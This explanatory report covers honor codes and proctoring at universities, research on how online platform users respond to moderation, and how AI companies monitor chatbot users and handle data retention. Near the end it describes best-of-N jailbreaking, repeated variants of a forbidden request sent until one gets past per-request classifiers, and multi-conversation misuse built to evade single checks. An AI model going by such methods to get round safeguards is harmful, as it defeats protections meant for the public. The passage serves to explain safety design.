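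So Princeton students were always monitored by their classmates, at least on paper. If students cheat less under such a code, it could be because the university trusts them or because they fear their classmates will turn them in.

### Less cheating at honor-code colleges

McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed 6,096 students at 31 American colleges for *Academic dishonesty* (1993). Students at the 14 colleges with honor codes admitted to less cheating than students at the others. William Bowers had found the same in a survey of 99 campuses in the 1960s, and McCabe found it again in later surveys. Williams and colleagues cite one in which 23% of students at colleges with traditional codes admitted to serious cheating on a test in the past year, compared with 45% at colleges without a code.

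*Academic Integrity in Undergraduate Life at Duke University* (Ruderman and Kiss, 2006) gives detailed figures from McCabe's 2005 survey. The table shows the share of students who said they had done or seen each behavior at least once.

| Behaviour | Honor-code colleges | Other colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Got questions or answers from someone who had already taken the test | 8% | 21% |
| Falsified lab data | 11% | 21% |
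| Worked with others without permission | 24% | 40% |
| Copied a few sentences from an electronic source without a footnote | 28% | 35% |
| Saw another student cheat on a test | 23% | 42% |

The last row matters because students who have made a pledge may be reluctant to confess to breaking it, but should find it easier to say that they saw someone else cheat. Even that could be awkward at a college that requires students to report cheating, because a student who saw it and kept quiet also broke the code.

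The bigger problem is that honor-code colleges differ from others in ways that could affect cheating. They are typically private, small or medium-sized, and often affiliated with a church, according to *The Evolution of Collegiate Honor Codes* (Merhar, Fash and Kuncel, 2024). McCabe and Treviño also began their sample with colleges that had attended a conference on honor systems, which were probably unusually interested in the subject. McCabe (2024), in a review of his research, suggests that honor codes attract students who don't cheat and put off those who want to. Merhar and colleagues cite two studies that found no benefit from simply having a code, and note that McCabe and Treviño themselves found less cheating at some colleges without codes than at some with long-standing ones.

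Duke introduced a new honor code in 2003. Between 2000 and 2005, the share of older students who admitted getting questions from someone who had already taken a test fell from 24% to 8%, and the share who admitted making up or falsifying a bibliography fell from 19% to 10%. But both shares were already falling before the new code, from 36% and 29% in 1995. Only 31% of the students invited to the 2005 online survey answered it, so honest students may have been more likely to take part.

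Even if codes reduce cheating, trust may not be the reason. McCabe, who was a Princeton student in the early 1960s, later talked to about a hundred of his classmates about the code. Only one knew of any attempt to cheat. McCabe concluded that most had obeyed the code chiefly because they feared expulsion. He also found that students' beliefs about whether their peers cheat predicted their own cheating better than anything else he measured. This fits the idea that people are more honest when they are confident that others are too, and it suggests that a code could fail quickly once students think cheating is common.

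### Students who would not report one another

Students were reluctant to report cheating long before AI. Merhar and colleagues write that Stanford's first attempt at an honor system, in the 1890s, failed for this reason. In a 1999 survey, 30% of students at honor-code colleges said they would report another student they saw cheating on a major test, but only 6% said they would report a friend. At other colleges, 13% said they would report another student and 2% a friend, according to Kansas State University's *Student Academic Dishonesty Survey Preliminary Report*. At Middlebury, a Vermont college with an honor code, 35% of 377 students in a 2013 survey admitted breaking the code in the past year, and 97% of those said nobody had caught them, according to The Middlebury Campus' *Cheating Hardly a Secret*.

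Students rarely report cheating they know about. In a 2025 survey of 501 graduating seniors by Princeton's student newspaper, 45% said they had known of a violation and not reported it, while only two people (0.4%) said they had reported one. These figures come from an Inside Higher Ed article republished by AACRAO, an association of university registrars and admissions officers.

At Stanford, students reported two of the 136 honor-code violations recorded in 2018–19 and none of the 393 in 2020–21, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to begin exam proctoring following pilot program* (2026). The 2018–19 figure is better evidence that the honor system had failed, because Stanford taught mostly online in 2020–21 due to the pandemic, and students could rarely have seen one another cheat.

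Students who see cheating have good reasons to keep quiet, because reporting benefits the whole class while the reporter alone bears the social consequences. Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, a chemistry lecturer who helped lead Stanford's working group on academic integrity, told The Stanford Daily that students had come to her after exams, very upset that they had seen someone cheat. Often they didn't know the cheater's name because the class was large, or they felt uncomfortable being a witness. At Princeton, Jarrett and Gordin write, students feared that their peers would shame them or publish their personal details online. Many reported anonymously instead, which made the cases hard to investigate.

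### The votes at Stanford and Princeton

Under Stanford's honor code, which dates from 1921, students promised to hold themselves and each other to account, and instructors promised not to take unreasonable precautions against cheating, which ruled out proctoring. Stanford began a pilot of proctored exams in 2024, and on April 23, 2026, its Faculty Senate voted unanimously to allow them across the university, according to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026). Since September 1, instructors have been allowed, but not required, to proctor in-person exams. The new rules recommend that all sections of a course take the same approach, according to Stanford University's *Updates to Stanford's Policy on Proctoring* (2026).

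Princeton went further on May 11, when its faculty voted, with one vote against, to have teaching staff supervise every in-class exam from July 1 (Bonette, 2026, *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*). Students still sign the pledge, must report cheating, and judge the cases. The proctors serve as witnesses. If they suspect a student of cheating, they don't interrupt but write down what they saw and report it to the Honor Committee, which weighs their evidence as it would anyone else's.

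Other colleges had already moved toward proctoring. Dartmouth has let instructors proctor exams since June 2024, according to Dartmouth's *Exams and Proctoring*. Middlebury's economics department began proctoring in 2014, before students had chatbots, but a proposal to extend proctoring to the whole college failed in December 2025.

Jarrett and Gordin said AI contributed to Princeton's return to proctoring in two ways. Students can now get answers from a small device that classmates are unlikely to notice. Professors have also replaced many take-home exams with in-class ones since the pandemic, and especially since chatbots appeared, so more of a student's grade depends on in-class exams.

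The other main reason was fairness to honest students. Poehlmann told Stanford's Faculty Senate that the old system placed an "unsustainable moral burden" on students, who had to choose between cheating to keep up and reporting their peers. This complaint also predates AI. In an earlier survey of 319 Stanford students, more than a third thought the honor code penalised honest students because others ignored it, according to Stanford Magazine's *Whose Idea Was That*. Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton sociologist, said much of the demand for proctors there came from students who felt they could no longer enforce the code.

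Proctors may not catch much AI use. Light supervision did not stop students copying from their neighbours in the German exams, and a phone in a lap or a pair of smart glasses is probably harder to spot than a student looking at someone else's paper. Tricia Bertram Gallant, who runs the academic integrity office at the University of California, San Diego, calls proctoring "medium-security" and thinks it can work well in a class of 30, but much less well in a class of 600. When Princeton's faculty voted, the university had not yet decided how many proctors a large exam would need.

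### How much cheating AI has caused

Jarrett and Gordin attribute the demand for proctors to a perception that cheating in exams had become widespread, but they don't estimate how common it was. Some evidence from 2026 comes from Brown, where the economist Roberto Serrano let students in an advanced course take their exams at home after a fatal shooting on campus. The midterm average was 96, compared with the 60s to the 80s in earlier years, and nearly half of the class got 100. When he and his assistants put the exam into ChatGPT, it produced an odd, roundabout solution to one problem that many students had also given. He then moved the final exam to a classroom, and the average was 48.6 (Svrluga 2026, *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*).

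The fall from 96 to 48.6 doesn't measure how much students cheated, because the two exams had different questions and students had only three hours for the final. Those who had expected a take-home final may also have studied less for it. The class had 86 students signed up, about three times the normal number, and Serrano suspects that the promise of take-home exams attracted some of them. If so, his course is an example of how a lack of supervision can attract people who plan to cheat, whereas McCabe thought honor codes attracted honest students.

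The withdrawals are stronger evidence of cheating. After Serrano announced that the final would be in person, 27 students dropped the course, 22 of whom had perfect midterms. About half of the students with perfect scores left, compared with roughly one in nine of the rest. Some may have been innocent and worried about suspicion, but students who have mastered a subject don't usually drop it because the exam is in person. The students who left had all signed an academic integrity pledge at the midterm, which evidently did not stop the cheating.

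The largest survey of AI cheating suggests that it was much less common, at least in early 2024. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues published the survey in *Science* in May 2026, with responses from more than 95,000 students at 20 American research universities. They estimate that at least 9% had used AI to cheat, but accounts differ on whether that is a share of all students or only of those who used AI. Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for Berkeley, writes that it is a share of AI users. If so, about 6% of all students had cheated with AI, since about two-thirds used it.

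Chirikov calls the estimate conservative, because students had to recognise that what they did was against the rules. He also says the survey already feels like it comes "from a past life". In the United Kingdom, the share of undergraduates who use AI rose from 66% in 2024 to 95% in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI*. The survey also asked only whether students had submitted AI-generated content as their own work while knowing that it might not be allowed. Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell, biology education researchers at Arizona State University, point out in Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026) that this leaves out using AI to answer multiple-choice and other closed questions, including in exams. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the exam-room cheating that worried Princeton.

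Later surveys give higher figures, although they asked students directly and in different words. In 2025, 28% of the Princeton seniors said they had used ChatGPT on an assignment that specifically banned it, more than twice the share the year before. In a British survey of more than 6,000 students, 67% of those who used AI in their studies said they would not use it on an assessment if told not to, and 5.2% admitted using it always or most of the time even when they knew it was banned, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026).

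### Objections from students and alumni

In a survey of 806 Princeton students, 50.1% favored proctored exams and 44.9% opposed them, a difference of about 42 people that could arise by chance even in a random sample. Opponents argued that students should behave honorably and that faculty and students should trust each other, as the code had assumed since 1893.

Most of the alumni who commented on Bonette's article were unhappy. Randy Evans, class of 1969, thought the university was implying that it expects students to cheat and then lie when they sign the pledge. This is the argument that monitoring signals distrust. James Wright, class of 1958, remembered "a tiny surge of pride" each time he signed, and expected the change to diminish it. Monitoring might crowd out that motive even though students will still sign the pledge. David Siebert, class of 1981, approved of the change and predicted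 that grades would drop.

Evans and two other alumni wanted the university to change the exams instead. Evans and Peter Turchi, a former engineering professor, described open-book exams in which looking something up was not cheating. Such exams would remove the gain from cheating instead of raising the chance of detection, but they worked best when a book could supply a formula and the student still had to solve the problem, and AI can often do both. Chirikov raises a related concern that supervised exams test a narrow range of skills and leave out those that need weeks of work.

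At Stanford, students had largely opposed proctoring when the faculty first introduced it. They feared that it would make the campus more hostile and distrustful, and that proctors' unconscious biases would lead them to watch Black and brown students more closely. Bob Ottilie, an alumnus who founded a group that campaigns on student discipline, argues that the university's disciplinary office presumes students are guilty and so pushes them to plead guilty. If he is right, proctors could send more students into an unfair process.

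Some honest students like having a proctor. Randolph College in Virginia has an honor code but lets students take tests in a proctored room. Holly Tatum, a psychologist there, says many choose to, because nobody can then accuse them of cheating. Bertram Gallant calls Princeton's proctors a "gift" to students, who can now concentrate on their own exams.

### Whether proctors will make students less honest

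Neither university has tested whether proctoring weakens honesty. Stanford has published feedback on its pilot. Instructors said proctoring helped them assess students and made the rules clearer, and some students said it was fairer. These opinions can't show whether cheating fell, or whether students became more or less honest in unsupervised work.

The decisions to bring back proctors show that an honor code can fail when it depends on students monitoring one another and they won't do it. They don't show that trust fails, because the codes had always relied partly on students expecting classmates to report them for cheating. By 2026, students had little reason to expect that.

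Earlier research gives some reasons to expect proctoring to crowd out less honesty than monitoring does in many workplaces. Princeton's rule applies to everyone, so students have little reason to take it personally, and many of them asked for it. In Tyran and Feld's experiment, a small penalty increased cooperation only when the participants had voted for it. But nearly half of the Princeton students surveyed opposed the change, and they may respond like people who had control imposed on them.

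If proctoring crowds out honesty, the effect would be most visible in essays and problem sets, which students still do without supervision and where AI is easiest to use. Under Stanford's optional policy, the departments with the most cheating will probably adopt proctoring first, which would bias a comparison between courses with and without proctors. Stanford could avoid this by choosing at random which large courses start proctoring in the first year, then comparing how much students in the two groups cheat on unsupervised coursework.

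## How do online platform users respond to rules, warnings and bans?

Users mostly respond by breaking fewer rules, at least where the platform can see them. The reductions range from about 6% after a polite prompt on Twitter to roughly half in the week after Facebook deleted a comment and sent a warning. Researchers have found little sign of a backlash on the platforms themselves, but they usually can't tell whether people who stopped took the same behaviour to another account or site.

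Platforms resemble AI services more closely than classrooms do. On both, users don't know the people who enforce the rules, software does much of the detection, and people who lose an account can often open another. Frey expected monitoring to do the most damage in personal relationships, so by his reasoning it should offend people less on a platform than in a small office.

### Showing people the rules

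Reddit consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, where volunteer moderators set rules and remove posts that break them. In r/science, which had 13.5 million subscribers, moderators were removing about 52% of newcomers' comments. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a 29-day experiment that pinned the rules to the top of randomly chosen discussions. The moderators did not know which ones.

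Across 2,190 discussions, newcomers wrote 70% more comments where the rules appeared, and their comments were eight percentage points more likely to follow the rules. More newcomers joined in, despite some people's worry that strict rules would have a chilling effect. Matias acknowledges that moderators may still have had to remove more comments in total. For example, if newcomers wrote 100 comments in a discussion without the rules and moderators removed 52, then with the rules displayed newcomers would write 170 and moderators would remove 44% of them, or about 75. Matias also can't tell whether the rules changed how people behaved or drew in people who would have behaved well anyway, because his software recorded only the accounts that commented.

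Reddit later built a tool that applies the rules while a person is still writing. In r/AskReddit, for example, it can tell users that a title must end with a question mark and block the post until it does. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, tested the tool with 97,616 users in 33 volunteer subreddits, giving it to a random half. Users with the tool submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts were still up after 72 hours. Reddit's automatic filter removed 35% fewer posts, and people were about as active in the subreddits as before. The experiment shows how much rule-breaking a platform can prevent without punishing anyone, though forgetting a question mark isn't dishonest.

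*Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025), a study of thousands of subreddits, found that members' opinions of how their community was run improved as soon as it added rules, but that the improvement typically faded after about six months.

### Asking people to think again

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week experiment with 219,052 Twitter users who had written a reply that an algorithm judged offensive. Before the reply went out, half of them saw a prompt that asked whether they wanted to review it and let them edit, delete or send it. This group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the other half, but about as many replies overall.

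Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. Of 100 edited replies that the researchers compared with the originals, 37 were less offensive and 18 only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. The algorithm that triggered the prompt also counted the offensive replies, so any disguised swear word it missed would look like an improvement. But users disguised swear words in only about 4% of prompted replies and cancelled or toned down about 17%, so most of the improvement was probably real.

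The more often users saw Twitter's prompt, the more likely they were to send the reply unchanged. Still, 12.9% fewer users in the prompted group later wrote five or more offensive replies. That figure counts replies before the prompt could stop them, so some people had apparently begun to write differently. The prompt threatened no penalty, but it showed users that Twitter was checking replies, so some may have been cautious rather than thoughtful.

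General appeals to good behaviour seem weaker than Twitter's prompt. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 people one of several messages as they entered a simulated newsfeed. The messages appealed to social norms, empathy, reputation or calm reflection, and none of the seven kinds significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. Twitter's prompt may have done better because it was about a particular reply and appeared just before the user sent it.

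### After a first or second offence

Facebook's software scores each comment by how likely it is to break the rules against violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments that score above one threshold, so that readers see them only if they change a setting. It deletes comments that score above a higher threshold and warns the commenter. Commenters with a recent violation also can't post for 24 hours.

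Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used these thresholds as a natural experiment on 412 million comments by American adults. A comment scoring just above the deletion threshold is almost the same as one scoring just below it, so a sudden difference in what the two writers do next should come from the deletion. The table shows the estimated change per person, excluding the 24 hours of any suspension. Asterisks mark changes that are not statistically significant.

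| Sanction | Later comments hidden or deleted, 7 days | Later comments hidden or deleted, 28 days | Comments and posts, 7 days | Comments and posts, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offence: deletion and warning | −0.12 | −0.19 | −4.6 | −2.0* |
| Repeat offence: deletion, warning and suspension | −0.11 | −0.28 | −3.4* | −9.8* |

First offenders just below the deletion threshold wrote about 13 comments each in the following week, and Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23 comments per person. Deletion cut violations by about half, but it also cut commenting by about a third, so violations fell partly because people commented less. By 28 days they were commenting almost as much as before and the fall in violations had lasted, which is better evidence that they had changed what they wrote.

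Repeat offenders also broke fewer rules after a suspension. There were far fewer of them than first-time offenders, and the estimates of how much they commented afterward are so uncertain that suspensions could have driven away many of them or none. The study also can't show whether suspensions work better than warnings, because people who have offended twice differ from people who have offended once.

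Hiding comments made no detectable difference to their writers' later behaviour, perhaps because it comes without a warning. Hidden comments are also milder than deleted ones, so their writers may have had less to change. Deletion also affected other people in the thread. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, Facebook later hid or deleted about 0.9 fewer of their comments, perhaps because they had one less provocation to answer.

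Deterrence explains these results at least as well as a change of conscience does. Someone whose comment disappears at once has learned that Facebook can detect comments like it, and may also have learned how to phrase a threat so that the software misses it. Evidence from r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum with human moderators, also fits deterrence. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) used variation in how long moderators took to remove comments to isolate the effect of removal, and found that people broke fewer rules afterwards. Other improvements, such as less toxic language, appeared in a simpler before-and-after comparison, but the researchers could not show that removal had caused them.

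### Explanations, and who gives them

Many people don't understand why they have been punished. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators removed their posts, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed than users who didn't. A newer study of about 10,000 Reddit users, described in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026), found that violations fell after removals, and fell further when users got an explanation or guidelines.

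Moderators choose when to explain their decisions, and they may do so more often for people who seem to have made an honest mistake. Those people would probably have behaved better afterward anyway, so comparing users who received explanations with users who didn't may overstate the effect of explanations.

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, studied 11.8 million Reddit removals between 2021 and 2025 that came with an explanation, and compared the explanations by wording and sender. Longer explanations were associated with more repeat violations, especially for harmful or illegal content. A short explanation may still be better than none, so this finding does not contradict the earlier studies. The association may also arise because moderators write longer explanations to the users who worry them most.

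Users complied more, and fewer of them withdrew, when a bot removed their content than when a human moderator did. On a scale from 0 to 1, compliance was 0.045 higher after removal by a bot than by an individual moderator, and 0.078 higher than after removal by a moderator team's shared account. Zhou and colleagues think people take a bot's decision less personally. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, givers likewise objected much less to a minimum that no other player had chosen.

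The bots had easier cases, though. More than half of their removals were for account problems, such as a new account or too few of the points Reddit users earn from one another, which a person can fix by waiting. The bots' advantage persisted within each type of violation and was largest for harmful content, but moderators probably still handled the harder cases.

Public removal explanations don't seem to discourage onlookers from posting. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) compared users of r/AskReddit and r/science who had seen someone else receive a removal explanation with similar users who hadn't, and those who had seen one later posted more.

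### Whether fair treatment reduces reoffending

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how an authority makes, explains and enforces its rules, including whether it listens to people. The legal scholar Tom Tyler has long argued that people obey authorities they consider fair even when nobody is checking. If so, fair enforcement would reinforce honesty.

Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, surveyed people whom Twitter had recently told to delete a tweet for abuse, hateful conduct or promoting self-harm, then checked their records for 90 days, during which 22% broke a rule again. People who thought the process had been fair were less likely to reoffend. Their sense of fairness depended more on their view of the process than on whether they agreed with the decision, and most of all on feeling that Twitter had treated them with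 respect.

Perceived fairness was weakly linked to reoffending. Together with past violations, it explained only 3% of the variation in who reoffended. Only 5.6% of the people who saw the invitation started the survey, and people who already intend to follow the rules may be more inclined to call the process fair. A later study by Katsaros and colleagues found no significant link between perceived fairness and later removals, according to *Psychology of Content Moderation*, a set of course slides. But the study's estimate was in the same direction as Twitter's and too imprecise to rule out an equally small effect. People in that study who thought enforcement was fair did report more of other users' posts.

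The best evidence that treatment itself matters comes from an earlier experiment on Facebook, which Katsaros and colleagues cite. Tyler and colleagues found that users who received information about the rules in the week after a removal had fewer posts removed later than users who didn't.

That information may have worked simply by teaching people the rules. In the Twitter survey, a quarter of respondents thought Twitter had no rules about behaviour or weren't sure, although it had just punished them for breaking one. When asked why they had posted the tweet, 33% said they thought it was appropriate and 19% said they were defending themselves or someone else. Only 1.6% said they wanted to harm someone. People may hide malice from a survey that Twitter helped to run, but if even half of these answers are sincere, much of the improvement after a warning comes from people who had misunderstood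 the rules and had no wish to break them.

### Warnings to people looking for illegal material

People who search for sexual images of children usually know it is wrong, so warning them is a better test of deterrence. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, studied a warning that Pornhub has shown British users since February 2021 when they search for terms it associates with such material. In March 2022 the site added a chatbot that directed people to a confidential helpline.

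The share of searches that triggered the warning fell from 0.101% in July 2021 to 0.080% in July 2022. It rose to 0.088% in July 2023, when the chatbot was switched off for a few weeks, but the wording of the warning had also changed shortly before. Of about 2.2 million browsing sessions that triggered the warning in one year, 82% triggered it only once, while 5,637 kept triggering it.

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity that runs the helpline, says in *Chatbot* that one warning "was enough to deter users in 82% of sessions". The data don't support so strong a claim. Some people would have searched only once even without a warning, and the evaluators had no figures from before the warnings began. They also counted sessions, not people, so someone who returned in a private browser window would look like a new visitor. Users may have learned which words to avoid, which would reduce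 the number of warnings without reducing their interest.

The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times but led to only 490 visits to the charity's website and about 68 calls or chats with the helpline. Many people whose first action was a prohibited search stayed on Pornhub and watched legal videos. Scanlan and colleagues don't know how many then looked for illegal material on other sites or the dark web.

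### Bans, new accounts and other sites

After a platform bans people, its own records are a poor measure of how they behave. Suppose 100 users each post ten threats a month and the platform bans them all. Sixty stop. Ten return under new accounts and post as many threats as before, and 30 move to a site with no moderators, where they post 20 threats each. Threats on the platform fall by 90%, from 1,000 a month to 100, but the total across both sites falls by only 30%, to 700.

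In their review of earlier research, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that banning whole communities reduces their activity and their ability to attract new members, but may leave behind smaller, more radical groups that are harder for outsiders to see. They cite a study by Urman and Katz, which found that far-right groups on the messaging service Telegram grew very quickly at about the time mainstream platforms banned far-right figures. The timing doesn't prove that the banned users caused the growth, since the same political events could have prompted both. A ban can still do good if the people who move reach a much smaller audience.

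Bans also seem the most likely to cause a backlash. Alsup writes that they often provoke resentment and defiance, whereas a person whose post is removed can try again. A first warning gives someone who misunderstood the rules a reason to learn them, but a permanent ban gives them no reason to behave better on an account they can no longer use.

The evidence on people who return under new names is more limited, because most of these studies follow accounts. If someone abandons a Reddit account after a removal and opens another, they appear in the first account's records to have stopped posting, and any violation on the second account looks like a first offense.

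## How do AI companies watch their users, and how do users respond?

AI companies scan conversations with software, have people read some of those it flags, and respond with measures ranging from ending a chat to telling the police. Researchers know much less about how users react. Many businesses refused to use one of Anthropic's models when the company insisted on storing their conversations. Individual users say they worry about privacy, but many still tell chatbots intimate things. No published experiment seems to have varied how closely a company monitors its AI users and measured the effect on misuse.

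### From rule to penalty

A usage policy lists what people may not do with a provider's systems. The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, bans threats, weapons development, fraud, academic dishonesty and much else. It also bans circumventing safeguards and unsolicited safety testing, so even a well-meaning researcher breaks the rules by probing ChatGPT for weaknesses without permission.

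OpenAI writes in the policy that it assumes "the very best of our users", then says that it monitors them and may cut off those who break the rules. A company that wants to monitor people without insulting them might well choose this wording. But the reassurance may have little effect. In Zhao and colleagues' quizzes in China, calling the quiz a "trust exam" made no detectable difference once students knew the penalties.

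OpenAI used to require developers who built on its models to submit their applications for review in advance. In October 2022 it stopped making them wait for approval, and in November it dropped registration and said it would monitor for violations instead. The change gave those developers more freedom, so they had little reason to take monitoring as a sign of distrust. OpenAI still requires advance approval for law enforcement and national security uses, and for services that give other people direct access to its models.

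The model itself is the next safeguard after the policy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could help someone commit violence, while still answering neutral questions about it. Constantin's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will now give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. A historian should therefore get the same answer as an admirer of the attacker, so she has no reason to feel accused, even though the missing detail is inconvenient for her.

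Automated misuse classifiers run alongside the model and flag possible violations. OpenAI also uses blocklists, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Trained staff then review the flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for a closer look.

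If OpenAI decides that someone has committed a bannable offence, it aims to cut off their access immediately. It may also disable the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

On October 30, OpenAI announced two milder steps. ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone shows signs of fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such endings. These steps are OpenAI's closest equivalent to the warnings and short suspensions that reduced rule-breaking on Facebook. They may also work for the same reason, which is that users learn immediately that the company noticed.

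Anthropic's process is similar. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), staff can't read retained business conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. Every access is recorded in a log the reviewers can't alter, so Anthropic monitors its reviewers as well as its users. Google was blunter, at least in 2025, when its privacy notice for Gemini apps advised users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

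### When the company tells the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026). It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Its criteria are flexible, because a person planning violence may never mention a target or a date to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so OpenAI referred roughly one in 4.5 million of them over those three months. This rate is weak evidence about deterrence, which depends on the risk facing someone who actually plans violence, and nobody knows how many such people use ChatGPT. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

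OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and cites two news reports. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accuse of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

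The case suggests that monitoring can lead the police to someone who may be dangerous, but not that it discourages people from making plans. If the accusation is true, the farmer either didn't know that OpenAI might report him or knew and wasn't deterred.

Governments also ask OpenAI for data. In the first half of 2026 they made 146 requests for users' content, 620 for other data and 28 in emergencies, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives 75, 224 and 10 for the previous six months. OpenAI handed over data in response to 62 of those 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. Even after the rise in requests, OpenAI now goes to the authorities on its own initiative more often in three months than governments asked it for content in six.

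OpenAI reports child abuse on a different scale, sending 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so people who upload it are much more likely to be reported than people who break most other rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (2026), from November, adds interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. Pornhub tried something similar with its chatbot, but very few users contacted the helpline.

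A year before OpenAI published the referral figure, its chief executive argued in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that chats deserve unusual protection (Altman, 2025). He compared them with conversations with a doctor or lawyer, which the law keeps confidential, and said OpenAI was lobbying for similar treatment. He allowed exceptions, including threats to someone's life and plans to harm others. Doctors sometimes have to break confidentiality for similar reasons, but they don't use software to screen every appointment for such cases.

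### The dispute over keeping conversations

Zero data retention is a provider's commitment not to keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI and Anthropic offer it to some business customers, such as banks and hospitals with legal duties to protect data. They don't offer it on consumer plans for ChatGPT or Claude.

A system that checks each request and then discards it can miss misuse that spans several requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and then, in a separate conversation, about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Houze said that each conversation looks like ordinary research, but the two together may reveal an attempted cyberattack.

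Anthropic's main example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A classifier that checks only one request at a time can't connect the attempts.

For this reason, Anthropic decided to keep all prompts to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, and covers what Anthropic calls Mythos-class models, including the widely available Claude Fable 5 and its successors. It changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, but businesses with zero retention had to give it up wherever they used the new models.

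Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, would not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the data retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called it essential for catching attacks spread over many requests.

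OpenAI saw an opportunity, and on August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The system would look for patterns across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Anthropic then relaxed its own rule. By September 1 it was introducing safeguards that it described as equivalent to zero retention, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the new scheme, which the company planned to phase in from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. The usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to them, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

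The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the conversations | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer, in its own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer, or OpenAI with encryption keys that the customer controls |
| Who learns about a flag | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI learns only the category and severity |
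| Whether the provider's staff read flagged conversations | A few approved reviewers can | Not required | No, except for suspected child abuse images or if the customer shares them |

The two newer schemes protect privacy better, but they make mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic notes that a person who reviews a flag can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI can take enforcement action based on a category and a severity score. A customer who disputes the decision may have to show OpenAI the conversations that the scheme was supposed to keep private.

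The promise that staff can't see the data is also narrower than it sounds. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, software has to unlock conversations to scan them, and neither company had explained how this would work or published an independent audit. OpenAI promised a technical white paper in September.

Stored data can also end up in court. During a copyright suit brought by The New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. The order stopped applying to new chats on September 26, 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI said its zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

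Anthropic's softened rule also means that when a flag goes to the customer, an employee who misuses Claude at work hears from their employer rather than from Anthropic. By Frey's reasoning about personal relationships, the flag could cause more resentment coming from a manager than from a distant company. But many employers already monitor their staff for security, and a manager can ask for an explanation before deciding whether anyone did anything wrong.

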